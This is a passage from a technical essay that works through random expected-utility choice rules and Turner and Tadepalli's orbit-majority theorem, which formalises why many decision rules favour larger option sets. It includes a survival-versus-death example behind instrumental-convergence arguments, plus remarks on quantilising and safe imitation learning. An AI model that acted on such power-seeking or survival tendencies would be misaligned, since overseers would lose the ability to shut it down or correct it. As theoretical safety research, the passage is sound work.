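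The harder direction starts from the choice probabilities and assigns probability p({x} | C, u) to the region N(C, x). Two menus can produce the same region, so we must check that both give it the same probability. Suppose that N(C, x) = N(C′, x′). Then C has the same shape of corner at x as C′ has at x′. Linearity lets us shrink and shift C′ until x′ lies on x and all its other options are mixtures of options in C. We then add to C any of these options it lacks. By extremeness, the added options have probability 0. By monotonicity, no old option's probability rises, and since the probabilities still sum to 1, none falls. Next we delete the options that came only from C. By monotonicity again, the probability of x can't fall, so x′ is at least as likely on C′ as x is on C. Exchanging the two menus gives the reverse inequality, so the probabilities are equal.

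It remains to show that when a region splits into parts, the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the region. We can split the vectors v under which the ghost is the best of the three sure outcomes by whether v ranks the cherry above the apple. To make this split with a menu, we mix each sure outcome with each option on the menu {cherry, apple}, giving this second menu a small weight. Each sure outcome becomes a close pair of options. Within the pair near the ghost, one option is best if v ranks the cherry above the apple, and the other is best if v ranks the apple above the cherry. As the weight on the second menu goes to 0, mixture continuity makes the pair's total probability approach the ghost's original probability. But the regions don't depend on the weight, so neither do their probabilities. The total is therefore constant and must equal the ghost's original probability.

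None of the four conditions follows from the other three. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) gives an example for each. The example for extremeness has two outcomes, and the options are ordered by their chance of the better one. The rule chooses the lowest option with probability 1/2 and divides the other half among the rest in proportion to how much each option's chance exceeds that of the option just below it. If the options' chances are 0, 0.5 and 1, the rule chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This rule is monotone, linear and continuous, but it violates extremeness because it gives probability 1/4 to the middle option, which is a mixture of the other two.

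When a rule satisfies all four conditions, its choices also determine the distribution of v, up to the scale of the utilities. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* gives a short proof for prizes of money, where more is always better. The proof fixes the utility of the smallest prize at 0 and that of the largest at 1, and compares one lottery with slightly altered versions of it. The choice frequencies give the distribution of every weighted sum of the other utilities, and by a theorem of Cramér and Wold these determine the joint distribution. When preferences violate independence, different mixes of preferences may produce the same choices. The distribution is still unique for one model of disappointment aversion, which adds a single parameter to expected utility. Uniqueness fails for the wider class of *betweenness preferences*, whose indifference curves are straight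 but need not be parallel. For *weighted expected utility*, a special case of betweenness, it holds with three prizes and fails with four or more.

Similar results hold for choosers who supply their own probabilities. *Random Choice and Private Information* (2016) gives six conditions that are necessary and sufficient for choice to maximise a random subjective expected utility.

### Testing Boltzmann choice

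Boltzmann choice violates extremeness. With T = 1, consider a menu of two sure outcomes, with utilities 1 and 0, and their half-and-half mixture, which has expected utility 0.5. The numerators for utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 are e ≈ 2.718, e^0.5 ≈ 1.649 and 1, so the mixture has probability 1.649/5.367 ≈ 0.31, whereas extremeness requires it to be 0.

Linearity fails too. Given the two sure outcomes, the rule chooses the better one with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. If we mix each of them half and half with the worse outcome, the expected utilities become 0.5 and 0, and the probability of choosing the better option falls to 0.62. A chooser who draws v at random would choose the better option equally often in both cases. Lowering the temperature makes the failures smaller but doesn't remove them. At T = 0.1, the rule still chooses the half-and-half mixture from the three-option menu with probability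 0.007.

Boltzmann choice fails even though a standard derivation presents it as maximising utility with random noise. In that derivation, we add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to the value of each option and take the highest total, which gives exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Because the noise is added to options, a mixture gets its own draw and can win. If the noise were added to the utilities of outcomes instead, the value of a mixture would be an average of noisy utilities, so it could never be higher than all of them. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* distinguishes models that add separate noise to each lottery from those that draw the utility function itself at random.

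A menu of sure outcomes has one option per outcome, so the two kinds of noise give the same choices. No single menu of this kind can show that a rule doesn't maximise a random expected utility, because if the rule takes the ghost, the cherry and the apple with probabilities a, b and c, a chooser who draws the utilities (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) with those probabilities will choose the same way. Gul and Pesendorfer discuss a condition due to Clark, called coherency, that tests whether choices from any limited collection of menus could come from a random utility. They find it hard to interpret as a statement about behaviour, whereas an experimenter can test monotonicity, linearity and extremeness directly.

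### Testing the other random rules

Uniformly random choice is monotone because adding options lowers the probability of choosing each existing one. It is linear because mixing every option with the same lottery doesn't change the number of options. It violates extremeness because it chooses the mixture from the three-option menu with probability 1/3.

It also breaks mixture continuity. Mixing the menu {ghost, apple} with itself, with weight λ = 0.49 on the first copy, gives four options: the two sure outcomes and two mixtures close to the coin flip. The rule gives the two mixtures a combined probability of 1/2. At λ = 0.5 they merge, leaving three options, and the coin flip gets probability 1/3. Boltzmann choice jumps in the same way. With utilities 1 and 0 and T = 1, the probability near the half-and-half mixture drops from 0.47 to 0.31 when the two options merge.

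Random satisficing also violates independence. With threshold 3, the ghost and the cherry are each chosen with probability 1/2. If we mix each half and half with the apple, the ghost mixture is chosen with probability 1 and the cherry mixture with probability 0, which violates linearity. Extremeness fails as well, because the half-and-half mixture of ghost and cherry has expected utility 7.5 and so is chosen with probability 1/3 when all three are on the menu. The rule is still monotone if the chooser picks uniformly when no option meets the threshold.

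Best of two draws and quantilising use only the ranking of the expected utilities, and mixing with a common lottery preserves rankings, so both rules are linear. But both break monotonicity, even though they never penalise an option for being better. Under best of two draws, the cherry beats the ghost only if both draws are cherries, so its probability is 1/4. Adding the apple raises this to 1/3, because the ghost is drawn less often and the cherry beats the apple. Under quantilising with q = 0.5, the cherry has probability 0 against the ghost alone, since the ghost fills the whole top half. With the apple added, the top half covers one and a half options, the ghost and half of the cherry, so the cherry's probability is again 1/3.

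### Only the best and the worst

These failures have a common cause. For any menu whose options all have different expected utilities, we can build a second menu with the same expected utilities from the first menu's best and worst options and mixtures of those two. An EU-determined rule must give corresponding options on the two menus the same probabilities. Extremeness gives each mixture on the second menu probability 0, so the rule can choose only the best or worst option on either menu.

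Linearity then fixes how often the rule takes the best option and how often it takes the worst. For example, one pair of options might have expected utilities 10 and 5, and another 5 and 0. If we mix both options in the first pair half and half with the apple, and both options in the second pair half and half with the cherry, each pair becomes 5 and 2.5. An EU-determined rule must therefore take the better option equally often in both original pairs. The same argument works for every pair of unequal expected utilities, so the rule takes the better option with the same probability, a, in every such pair. By monotonicity, adding further options can't raise the best option's probability above a or the worst option's above 1 − a. No other option has positive probability, so these probabilities remain exactly a and 1 − a.

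When no options tie, an EU-determined rule maximises a randomly drawn expected utility only if it takes the best option with a fixed probability a and the worst otherwise. Such a rule is equivalent to drawing u with probability a and −u with probability 1 − a, then maximising the expected value of whichever is drawn. Setting a = 1 gives maximising, and a = 0 gives minimising. Turner and Tadepalli's definition therefore covers many choosers that neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem describes.

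When options tie, even a maximising rule can violate extremeness if it depends only on expected utilities. With utilities (10, 5, 0), the cherry, the coin flip and their half-and-half mixture (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) all have expected utility 5. If the menu consists of these three, an EU-determined rule must give each of them probability 1/3, but extremeness requires the mixture to get 0. Gul and Pesendorfer break ties by drawing a second utility vector and taking the tied option that is best under it. In their example with three prizes, the tied options lie on a line, and the two at the ends get 1/2 each. Someone who splits equally among tied options still always takes a best option, so he appears in the table as a maximiser.

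| Rule, with u fixed | Monotone | Linear | Extreme | Mixture continuous | Utility it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | yes | yes | except at ties | except at ties | u |
| Minimising | yes | yes | except at ties | except at ties | −u |
| Best with probability a, otherwise worst | yes | yes | except at ties | except at ties | u or −u, drawn at random |
| Second best | no | yes | no | no | none |
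| Uniformly random | yes | yes | no | no | none |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | yes | no | no | no | none |
| Best of 2 draws | no | yes | no | no | none |
| Satisficing, t = 3 | yes | no | no | no | none |
| Quantilising, q = 0.5 | no | yes | no | no | none |

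## Why does symmetry favour larger sets of options?

Most of the rules in the last table don't maximise any expected utility, but like the rules that do, they favour a large enough set of options over a smaller one in most arrangements of the utilities. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for every EU-determined rule. Their proof needs only that the names of the outcomes make no difference to the rule's choices, and that the probability of choosing from a set is never lower than the probability of choosing from a part of it.

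### What makes one set larger than another

Turner and Tadepalli compare the sizes of two sets by how many copies of the smaller set the larger one contains, not by how many options each has. The copies come from swaps (mathematically, *involutions*), which are relabellings that exchange some outcomes in pairs and leave the rest alone. Applying the same swap twice therefore restores the original order. A set B contains a copy of A if some swap turns A into a subset of B.

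In the Pac-Man example, exchanging ghost and cherry turns A = {ghost} into {cherry}, and exchanging ghost and apple turns it into {apple}, so B = {cherry, apple} contains two copies of A. Lotteries can also have copies, which always have the same probabilities in a different order. With four outcomes, exchanging outcome 1 with 3 and outcome 2 with 4 turns (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4).

If there are several copies, the swap that produces one of them must not disturb the others. In Turner and Tadepalli's definition A.7, B contains n copies of A if there are swaps φ₁, …, φ_n such that

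- each φ_i turns A into a subset of B, which we write as B_i
- each φ_i leaves every other copy B_j unchanged.

The two Pac-Man swaps meet this condition, because swapping the ghost and the cherry doesn't affect the apple, and swapping the ghost and the apple doesn't affect the cherry.

The theorem also requires each swap φ_i to map the menu C to itself (φ_i C = C), as every relabelling does in the Pac-Man example.

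The conclusion concerns whole orbits. A rule has an orbit majority for B over A with factor n (definition 3.2) if every orbit satisfies

#{u′ : p(B | C, u′) > p(A | C, u′)} ≥ n × #{u′ : p(A | C, u′) > p(B | C, u′)}

where # means "the number of" and u′ runs through the orbit. Theorem A.13 can now be stated in full. If p is an EU-determined choice rule, B contains n copies of A, and each of the n swaps maps the menu C to itself, then p has an orbit majority for B over A with factor n. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, so at least twice as many vectors favour the fruits as favour the ghost, whatever utilities we start from.

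### Relabelling options and utilities together

An EU-determined rule has the form p(X | C, u) = g_{|X|,|C|}(V(X), V(C)), where V lists expected utilities. Suppose we apply the same relabelling φ to the set X, the menu C and the utilities u. Every option keeps its expected utility, because φx · φu = x · u. The sets also keep their sizes, because a relabelling never turns two different options into the same one. The function g therefore receives the same inputs as before, and

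p(φX | φC, φu) = p(X | C, u).

This property is joint invariance, and the argument just given is Turner and Tadepalli's proof of their lemma B.11. If φ also maps the menu to itself, we can replace φC with C:

p(φX | C, φu) = p(X | C, u).

We can now compare choices from the same menu under different utilities. For example, a Boltzmann chooser with temperature 5 who faces the three sure options with utilities (10, 5, 0) takes the ghost with probability 0.665. If we swap the utilities of ghost and cherry, he must take the cherry with the same probability.

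The rest of the proof uses joint invariance but not expected utility, so the theorem also covers some rules that are not EU-determined. One example is the cautious maximiser, who takes the least risky of the best options, provided that he splits any remaining ties equally. If he measures risk by, say, the variance of an option's utility, relabelling options and utilities together changes neither the risk nor his choice. The same is true of the pessimist who scores each option by its worst possible outcome.

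We also need the fact that, for any choice rule, if X′ is part of X, then p(X′ | C, u) ≤ p(X | C, u).

### One copy gives at least half

Suppose that B contains a copy of A through a swap φ, that φC = C, and that at some vector u the rule favours A. The menu is the same throughout, so we can leave C out of the notation. Then

p(B | φu) ≥ p(φA | φu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(φA | u) = p(A | φu).

Reading from left to right:

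- The copy φA is part of B, so choosing from B is at least as likely as choosing from the copy.
- By joint invariance, the copy at φu is exactly as likely as A was at u.
- By assumption, the rule favours A at u.
- The copy is part of B, so it is no more likely than B at u either.
- By joint invariance again, relabelling both the copy and u leaves the probability the same. The relabelled copy is φφA, which is A, because a swap undoes itself.

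The two ends of the chain give p(B | φu) > p(A | φu), so the rule favours B at φu. With Boltzmann choice at temperature 5, u = (10, 5, 0) and the exchange of ghost and cherry, the six numbers are

0.755 ≥ 0.665 = 0.665 > 0.335 ≥ 0.245 = 0.245.

We use swaps because of the last step in the chain. Suppose we instead moved the ghost's utility to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to the ghost. The probability of the ghost at the new vector would then equal the probability of the apple at the old one. If B contained only the cherry, we would know nothing about that probability.

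A swap never sends two different vectors to the same vector. So if k vectors in an orbit favour A, their images are k different vectors in the same orbit, all favouring B. Therefore, at least as many vectors in the orbit favour B as favour A, which is the theorem for n = 1.

### Retargetable rules

The counting step works whenever some relabelling turns every vector that favours A into one that favours B, whether or not the rule depends on expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule retargetable from A to B (definition 3.3). The chain above shows that an EU-determined rule is retargetable from A to B if B contains a copy of A and the swap maps the menu to itself.

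One example doesn't involve utilities. A chooser receives a number from 1 to 6, takes the ghost if the number is 1, and takes a fruit otherwise. Exchanging 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from the ghost to a fruit, and five of the six numbers lead to a fruit.

A rule can be retargetable even if changing the utilities has no effect on it, because the definition restricts a rule only at the vectors where it favours A. For example, uniformly random choice among the three sure options never favours the ghost, so it is retargetable from the ghost to the fruits. The rule that always ends with the ghost isn't retargetable, because no change of utilities moves it to a fruit.

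To get a factor larger than 1, we need several relabellings. Turner and Tadepalli's definition 3.5 allows us to pick n relabellings φ₁, …, φ_n for each orbit, on three conditions:

- Each φ_i turns every vector that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new vectors are among those we allow.
- Different relabellings never produce the same vector. If u′ and u″ both favour A and i ≠ j, then φ_i u′ ≠ φ_j u″.

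By their theorem 3.6, a rule satisfying all three conditions has an orbit majority with factor n. Suppose again that k vectors in an orbit favour A. Each φ_i sends them to k different vectors that favour B. By the last condition, no two relabellings have an image in common, so at least nk different vectors favour B.

The condition about allowed vectors matters only if we restrict the utilities in advance. Suppose we allow only vectors that give the ghost 10. The orbit of (10, 5, 0) then contains two allowed vectors, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), and a maximiser chooses the ghost under both. Both swaps that would make a fruit the best choice produce vectors that aren't allowed. Theorem A.13 avoids this problem by allowing every list of d numbers as a utility vector.

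### Several copies give a larger factor

To derive theorem A.13 from theorem 3.6, we still have to show that the images of different swaps don't overlap. Suppose they did. Then there would be two vectors u′ and u″, both favouring A, and two different swaps φ_i and φ_j that send them to the same vector w, so that w = φ_i u′ = φ_j u″. We can follow the probability of the copy B_j:

p(A | u″) = p(B_j | w) = p(B_j | u′) ≤ p(B | u′) < p(A | u′).

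The first equality follows from joint invariance for φ_j, which sends A to B_j and u″ to w. The second follows from joint invariance for φ_i, which sends u′ to w and leaves B_j unchanged. The next step holds because the copy B_j is part of B, and the last holds because u′ favours A.

So A is less likely at u″ than at u′. The same argument works with the two vectors exchanged and B_i in place of B_j, so A is also less likely at u′ than at u″. These can't both be true, so the images never overlap, which completes the proof of theorem A.13.

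The second equality is the only place where we need each swap to leave the other copies unchanged. Without that condition, the factor may not hold even for an EU-determined rule. Consider a menu of six lotteries, each giving one of the three Pac-Man outcomes with probability 60% and another with probability 40%. Every relabelling maps this menu to itself. Let A contain only the lottery x = (0.6, 0.4, 0). Let B contain y = (0, 0.4, 0.6), which we get from x by exchanging ghost and apple, and z = (0.6, 0, 0.4), which we get from x by exchanging cherry and apple. Both options in B are therefore copies of x. But exchanging ghost and apple also changes z to (0.4, 0, 0.6), which isn't in B.

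At every vector in the orbit of (10, 5, 0), the six lotteries have expected utilities 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2 in some order. Suppose a rule picks at random among the options with expected utility 8, 4 or 3, or from the whole menu if there are none. This rule is strange, but it depends only on expected utilities.

| Utilities (ghost, cherry, apple) | x | y | z | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
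| 10, 5, 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |

The rule favours A at three vectors in the orbit and B at the other three. Either swap alone guarantees that the rule favours B on at least half of the orbit, but the two together don't guarantee two-thirds, because both send the three vectors where the rule favours A to the same three where it favours B. For example, exchanging ghost and apple sends (10, 5, 0) to (0, 5, 10), and exchanging cherry and apple sends (0, 10, 5) to the same vector.

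Turner and Tadepalli give a different example, in which the copies meet the required conditions but the rule does not. They again use the three sure options and the two swaps that move the ghost, and define a function on the orbit of (1, 3, 2).

| Utilities (ghost, cherry, apple) | Value of {ghost} | Value of {cherry}, {apple} and both together |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
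| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 |

Each swap turns every vector that favours the ghost into one that favours the fruits. But applying both swaps to the three vectors that favour the ghost gives only three distinct vectors, each produced twice. For example, (3, 1, 2) comes from (1, 3, 2) by exchanging ghost and cherry, and from (2, 1, 3) by exchanging ghost and apple. The count is again three against three, so the function has an orbit majority with factor 1 but not with factor 2.

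Joint invariance fails here. Swapping the ghost and the cherry leaves the apple in place, so the apple should have the same value at (1, 3, 2) as at (3, 1, 2), but its value is 0 at one and 2 at the other. Some of the values are 2, so they aren't probabilities, but a choice rule can have the same defect. One such rule is to take the ghost at the first three vectors and toss a coin between the fruits at the other three.

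### Only whole copies count

If A and B have no option in common, the condition on the swaps also prevents the copies from overlapping. Suppose two copies, B_i and B_j, shared an option. The swap φ_i would send that option into A, because it belongs to B_i, and would also keep it inside B_j, which is part of B. A and B would then have an option in common, which contradicts the assumption.

If A has two sure outcomes and B has five others, B contains only two whole copies of A, with one option left over. The theorem gives a factor of 2, although B has two and a half times as many options. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, an earlier and less formal essay on optimal choice, discusses this gap. In one of its examples, dying leads to 2 final states and staying alive leads to 51. The larger set contains 25 whole copies of the smaller one, so survival is optimal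 in at least 25/26 of each orbit, about 96.15%. The essay conjectures that the true bound follows the exact ratio, which would give 51/53, or about 96.23%. In a note added in 2023, its author stands by the essay's narrow technical claims but calls them practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe.

When the menu consists of the 53 sure outcomes, every EU-determined rule favours the two death states over the other 51 in at most 2/53 of the orbit. For a maximiser with 53 different utilities, this is because the highest utility falls on each outcome equally often. In general, a rule favours the death states only if it gives them more than half of the probability between them. At any one utility vector, two pairs of outcomes can both have more than half only if they share an outcome. The 53 outcomes form 1,378 pairs, and at most 52 of these can all overlap with one another, namely those that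 contain one particular outcome. Across the orbit, the two death states take the place of every pair equally often, so the rule favours them in at most 52/1,378 of it, which is 2/53.

The difference between 25/26 and 51/53 is small, and the leftover options matter less as the number of copies grows. The 2021 paper on optimal policies conjectured that larger sets produce stronger tendencies. Turner and Tadepalli explain that, under this conjecture, if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, it should be better under at least 500 times as many reward functions. They prove this for optimal choice, measuring the number of options by the number of copies.

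### Four rules on the Pac-Man orbit

Turner and Tadepalli tabulate four rules on the orbit of (10, 5, 0), with the three sure options as the menu. The next table gives the probability of choosing the ghost under each rule. The probability of choosing a fruit is 1 minus this number.

| Utilities (ghost, cherry, apple) | Maximising | Minimising | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficing, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
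| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Vectors favouring the fruits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Vectors favouring the ghost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Maximising, minimising and Boltzmann choice each favour the fruits at four vectors and the ghost at two, which is exactly the factor of 2 that the theorem guarantees. Unlike the maximiser, the minimiser favours the ghost at the vectors where the ghost has utility 0.

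If the ghost has utility 10 or 5, one fruit also passes the satisficer's threshold of 3, and he takes the ghost or that fruit with equal probability. If the ghost has utility 0, only the fruits pass, so he takes one of them. He therefore favours the fruits at two vectors and is indifferent between the two sets at the other four.

Turner and Tadepalli write in the caption to these tables that two-thirds of the utility vectors strictly favour the fruits under every rule. This is wrong for the satisficer, since only one-third do by their own numbers. The theorem still holds, because two vectors strictly favour the fruits, none favours the ghost, and 2 is at least twice 0. The theorem guarantees a weak inequality for the whole orbit. By their lemma B.3, B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, because at least n/(n + 1) of the vectors without a tie favour B and the two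 sets are equally likely at the rest. For the satisficer, the fruits are at least as likely as the ghost at all six vectors.

The ghost and the fruits may even tie at every vector in an orbit. Suppose we add the lottery (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to the menu, and the rule picks the option whose expected utility is closest to the menu's average. On the orbit of (10, 4, 0), the average is always 14/3, which is also the new lottery's expected utility. The rule therefore always picks this lottery, and the ghost and the fruits both have probability 0 at all six vectors. The theorem then holds only trivially, because 0 is at least twice 0.

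The counts also depend on a rule's parameters. A satisficer with threshold 6 accepts only the best outcome, so it has the same 4–2 split as the maximiser. A satisficer with a threshold of 0 or less accepts every outcome and favours the fruits at all six vectors. Boltzmann choice also favours the fruits at all six once the temperature exceeds about 10.4, because the ghost's probability is then below one half even when its utility is 10. The factor of 2 is therefore a minimum, and many rules exceed it.

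### More options without copies

The result can fail if B has more options than A but contains no copy of it. Suppose A contains only outcome 1 for certain, (1, 0, 0), and B contains two lotteries over the other outcomes, (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). The menu consists of these three options, and the chooser maximises expected utility. He chooses A's option under four of the six utility functions in the orbit of (10, 9, 0), and an option from B under the other two.

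| Utilities | Sure outcome 1 | 50:50 lottery | 60:40 lottery | He chooses from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.4 | A |
| 10, 0, 9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 | A |
| 9, 10, 0 | 9 | 5 | 6 | A |
| 9, 0, 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0, 10, 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.6 | B |
| 0, 9, 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.4 | B |

B has twice as many options, but he chooses from A in four cases out of six. B contains no copy of A, because relabelling (1, 0, 0) always gives a sure outcome and B has none. The swaps also change the menu. For example, exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the 50:50 lottery into (0.5, 0, 0.5), which isn't available.

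Adding even a thousand more lotteries of the same kind to B wouldn't change the counts, as long as none gave outcome 2 or 3 a probability above 0.6. When outcome 1 has utility 9 and the other two have 10 and 0, no such lottery has an expected utility above 6. But if we replaced the two lotteries with outcomes 2 and 3 for certain, B would contain two copies of A, and the maximiser would choose from B in four cases out of six.

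Without copies, the majority depends on the utilities we start from, so the example doesn't show a general tendency towards A either. On the orbit of (10, 1, 0), with the same menu, the maximiser chooses from B in four cases and from A in two. When outcome 1 has the middle utility, which is now 1, both lotteries have a higher expected utility.

The condition on the menu also matters. Let A be the sure ghost and B the sure cherry, so that B contains a copy of A, and add a third option that gives the cherry with probability 90% and the apple with probability 10%. On the orbit of (10, 5, 0), a maximiser takes the ghost at three vectors and the sure cherry at only two. At the remaining vector, (0, 5, 10), he takes the third option, whose expected utility is 5.5. At the mirror-image vector, (5, 0, 10), he takes the ghost, whose utility is 5, because the menu has no corresponding lottery between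 the ghost and the apple. If we add one, with a 90% chance of the ghost and a 10% chance of the apple, exchanging ghost and cherry maps the menu to itself again, and the count becomes two against two.

### Combining rules

A chooser might follow one rule on some days and another on others. If both rules are EU-determined, the mixture also depends only on expected utilities, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose Pac-Man tosses a coin to decide between Boltzmann choice with T = 1 and satisficing with t = 3. He then takes the ghost with probability 0.747 when its utility is 10, with probability 0.253 when its utility is 5, and almost never when its utility is 0. He is more likely to take a fruit than the ghost at four utility vectors, and more likely to take the ghost at two.

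Lemma B.6 in Turner and Tadepalli is more general. Suppose that f₁, …, f_m are functions of a set, a menu and a utility vector, that all of them have joint invariance, and that none of them ever falls when we add options to the set. Combine them through any function G that increases in each of its inputs:

f(X | C, u) = G(f₁(X | C, u), …, f_m(X | C, u)).

Then f also has both properties. Relabelling everything leaves each f_i unchanged, so G receives the same inputs and gives the same result. Adding options to X can't lower any f_i, so it can't lower G. The proof of the orbit majority uses only these two properties of the rule, so the majority holds for f with the same factor n.

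G can be a weighted average, as in the coin-toss example. Turner and Tadepalli also mention multiplying two of the functions and adding the product to a third, which works for probabilities because they are never negative. The result can exceed 1, so it is no longer a probability, but this doesn't matter because the theorem only compares the value of B with the value of A.

We can also average over utility vectors instead of rules. If we draw u from a probability distribution D, the chance of choosing from X is the average of p(X | C, u) over D. Relabelling D means relabelling every vector it can produce. Lemma B.5 shows that if p is jointly invariant, so is the average, as long as p is regular enough for the average to exist. The orbit now consists of distributions, and the majority result holds with the same factor. For example, let D give (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0) equal chances. Its orbit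 contains three distributions, one for each outcome that can have utility 0. If the cherry or the apple has utility 0, the maximiser takes the ghost half the time, so the ghost and the fruits tie. If the ghost has utility 0, he always takes a fruit. So one distribution favours the fruits and none favours the ghost.

Lemma B.6 shows that mixing rules preserves joint invariance, and the orbit majority follows from that invariance. Without joint invariance, mixing can reverse an orbit majority. Suppose one rule takes the ghost for certain when its utility is 10 and with probability 0.49 otherwise. A second rule differs only in that it takes the ghost for certain when its utility is 5 instead of 10. On the orbit of (10, 5, 0), each rule favours the fruits at four vectors and the ghost at two. If we choose between the rules by tossing a fair coin, the ghost has probability 0.745 when its utility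 is 10 or 5, and 0.49 when it is 0. The mixture therefore favours the ghost at four vectors and the fruits at two.

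## Which choice rules escape the result?

If the sets and the menu are as theorem A.13 requires, the proof's only other conditions are that the rule is jointly invariant and that every utility vector is allowed. So a rule can escape the orbit majority only if it treats some outcomes differently because of their names, or if we limit the utility vectors it can receive. Replacing expected utility with another formula isn't enough by itself.

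### Other ways of valuing a gamble

Maximin takes the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The value of option x is the smallest u_j among the outcomes j with x_j > 0, the same score the pessimist used in the earlier examples. The rule isn't EU-determined, but it satisfies joint invariance if the chooser splits ties equally, because relabelling options and utilities together doesn't change this minimum.

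The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this rule from Γ-maximin, which is for choosers who have a set of probability distributions instead of one. Γ-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Each option then corresponds to several lotteries, one for each distribution. Relabelling these lotteries and the utilities in the same way leaves every expected utility unchanged, so Γ-maximin is invariant too.

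Risk-weighted expected utility is a more flexible alternative, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed for people who care about risk in a way that utilities alone don't capture. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates it with a choice between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up has utility 1 with probability 0.2, utility 4 with probability 0.5, utility 6 with probability 0.29 and utility 7 with probability 0.01. We can calculate its expected utility in steps. The worker gets at least 1 for certain, 3 more with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3, and a final 1 with probability 0.01, which gives

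1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak's theory applies a risk function r to each of these probabilities. The function never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If we order the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍d₎, and write P_i for the probability of getting outcome i or a later one in this order, the value of an option is

REU(x, u) = u₍₁₎ + the sum of r(P_i) × (u₍i₎ − u₍i−1₎) over i = 2, …, d.

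A cautious worker with r(p) = p² values the start-up at about 3.10, and so takes the stable job. A worker who likes risk, with r(p) = √p, values it at about 4.88 and takes the start-up. When r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

The formula contains utilities and the probabilities of doing at least that well, but no outcome names. Relabelling both lists leaves the utilities in the same order, with the same probabilities, so REU(φx, φu) = REU(x, u). If two outcomes have equal utilities, we can put them in either order, because the step between them is 0. The rule isn't EU-determined. At (10, 5, 0), the coin flip between ghost and apple has the same expected utility as the cherry, 5, but with r(p) = p² the rule values the flip at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the cherry at 5.

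The same argument applies to Maurice Allais's 1953 formula, which adds to expected utility a term for the standard deviation and skewness of the gamble's utilities. It also applies to every other rule that depends only on each option's probability of giving each level of utility. Dependence on expected utility is therefore sufficient for the orbit majority but not necessary. On the three sure options in the Pac-Man example, maximin and risk-weighted maximising make the same choices as ordinary maximising, because under all three rules the value of a sure outcome is its utility.

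If a chooser applied one risk function to gambles involving the ghost and another to all other gambles, his choices would depend on an outcome's name, so the argument wouldn't apply to him.

### Bias towards B is harmless

A rule can depend on the options' names and still not escape the result. If we take a jointly invariant rule and move some probability from A to B at each utility vector, every vector that favoured B still does, and no new vector favours A, so the majority for B keeps its factor. Lemma B.1 in Turner and Tadepalli uses this reasoning. For example, a Boltzmann chooser who always doubles the cherry's weight isn't jointly invariant, but at every vector he takes a fruit more often than he would without the doubling, so the factor of 2 still holds.

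Bias towards A can break the central step of the proof, which requires that when the rule favours A at u, the copy of A inside B is at least as likely at φu as A was at u. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser with T = 1 multiplies the ghost's weight by 200. At (5, 10, 0) he takes the ghost with probability 0.574. If we exchange the utilities of ghost and cherry, the proof requires the cherry to have at least that probability, but it has only 0.00003, because the extra weight stays with the ghost.

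### Imitation, defaults and prohibitions

Always choosing the ghost is the extreme case of such a bias, and imitation is a more useful case. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe imitators and demonstrators as policies for picking actions given what has happened so far. In a single decision, a perfect imitator takes each option with the same probability as the demonstrator, whatever u is. If the demonstrator takes the ghost 80% of the time, the imitator favours the ghost at all six vectors in the orbit of (10, 5, 0), and it favours the fruits at all six if the demonstrator instead takes a fruit 80% of the time.

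Imitation escapes the result only when the demonstrator favours A. The demonstrator may be a maximiser with utilities v. If we rearrange v instead of u, the imitator copies the demonstrator and ends up with a fruit in four of the six arrangements. Although rearranging u does not redirect the imitator, anyone who can choose the demonstrator can still do so.

A real imitator must also learn what the demonstrator would do. Cohen and colleagues propose one that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. These requests soon become rare. They prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded. When the event is dangerous, they call the imitator relatively safe. This guarantee, too, covers only events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator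 in charge.

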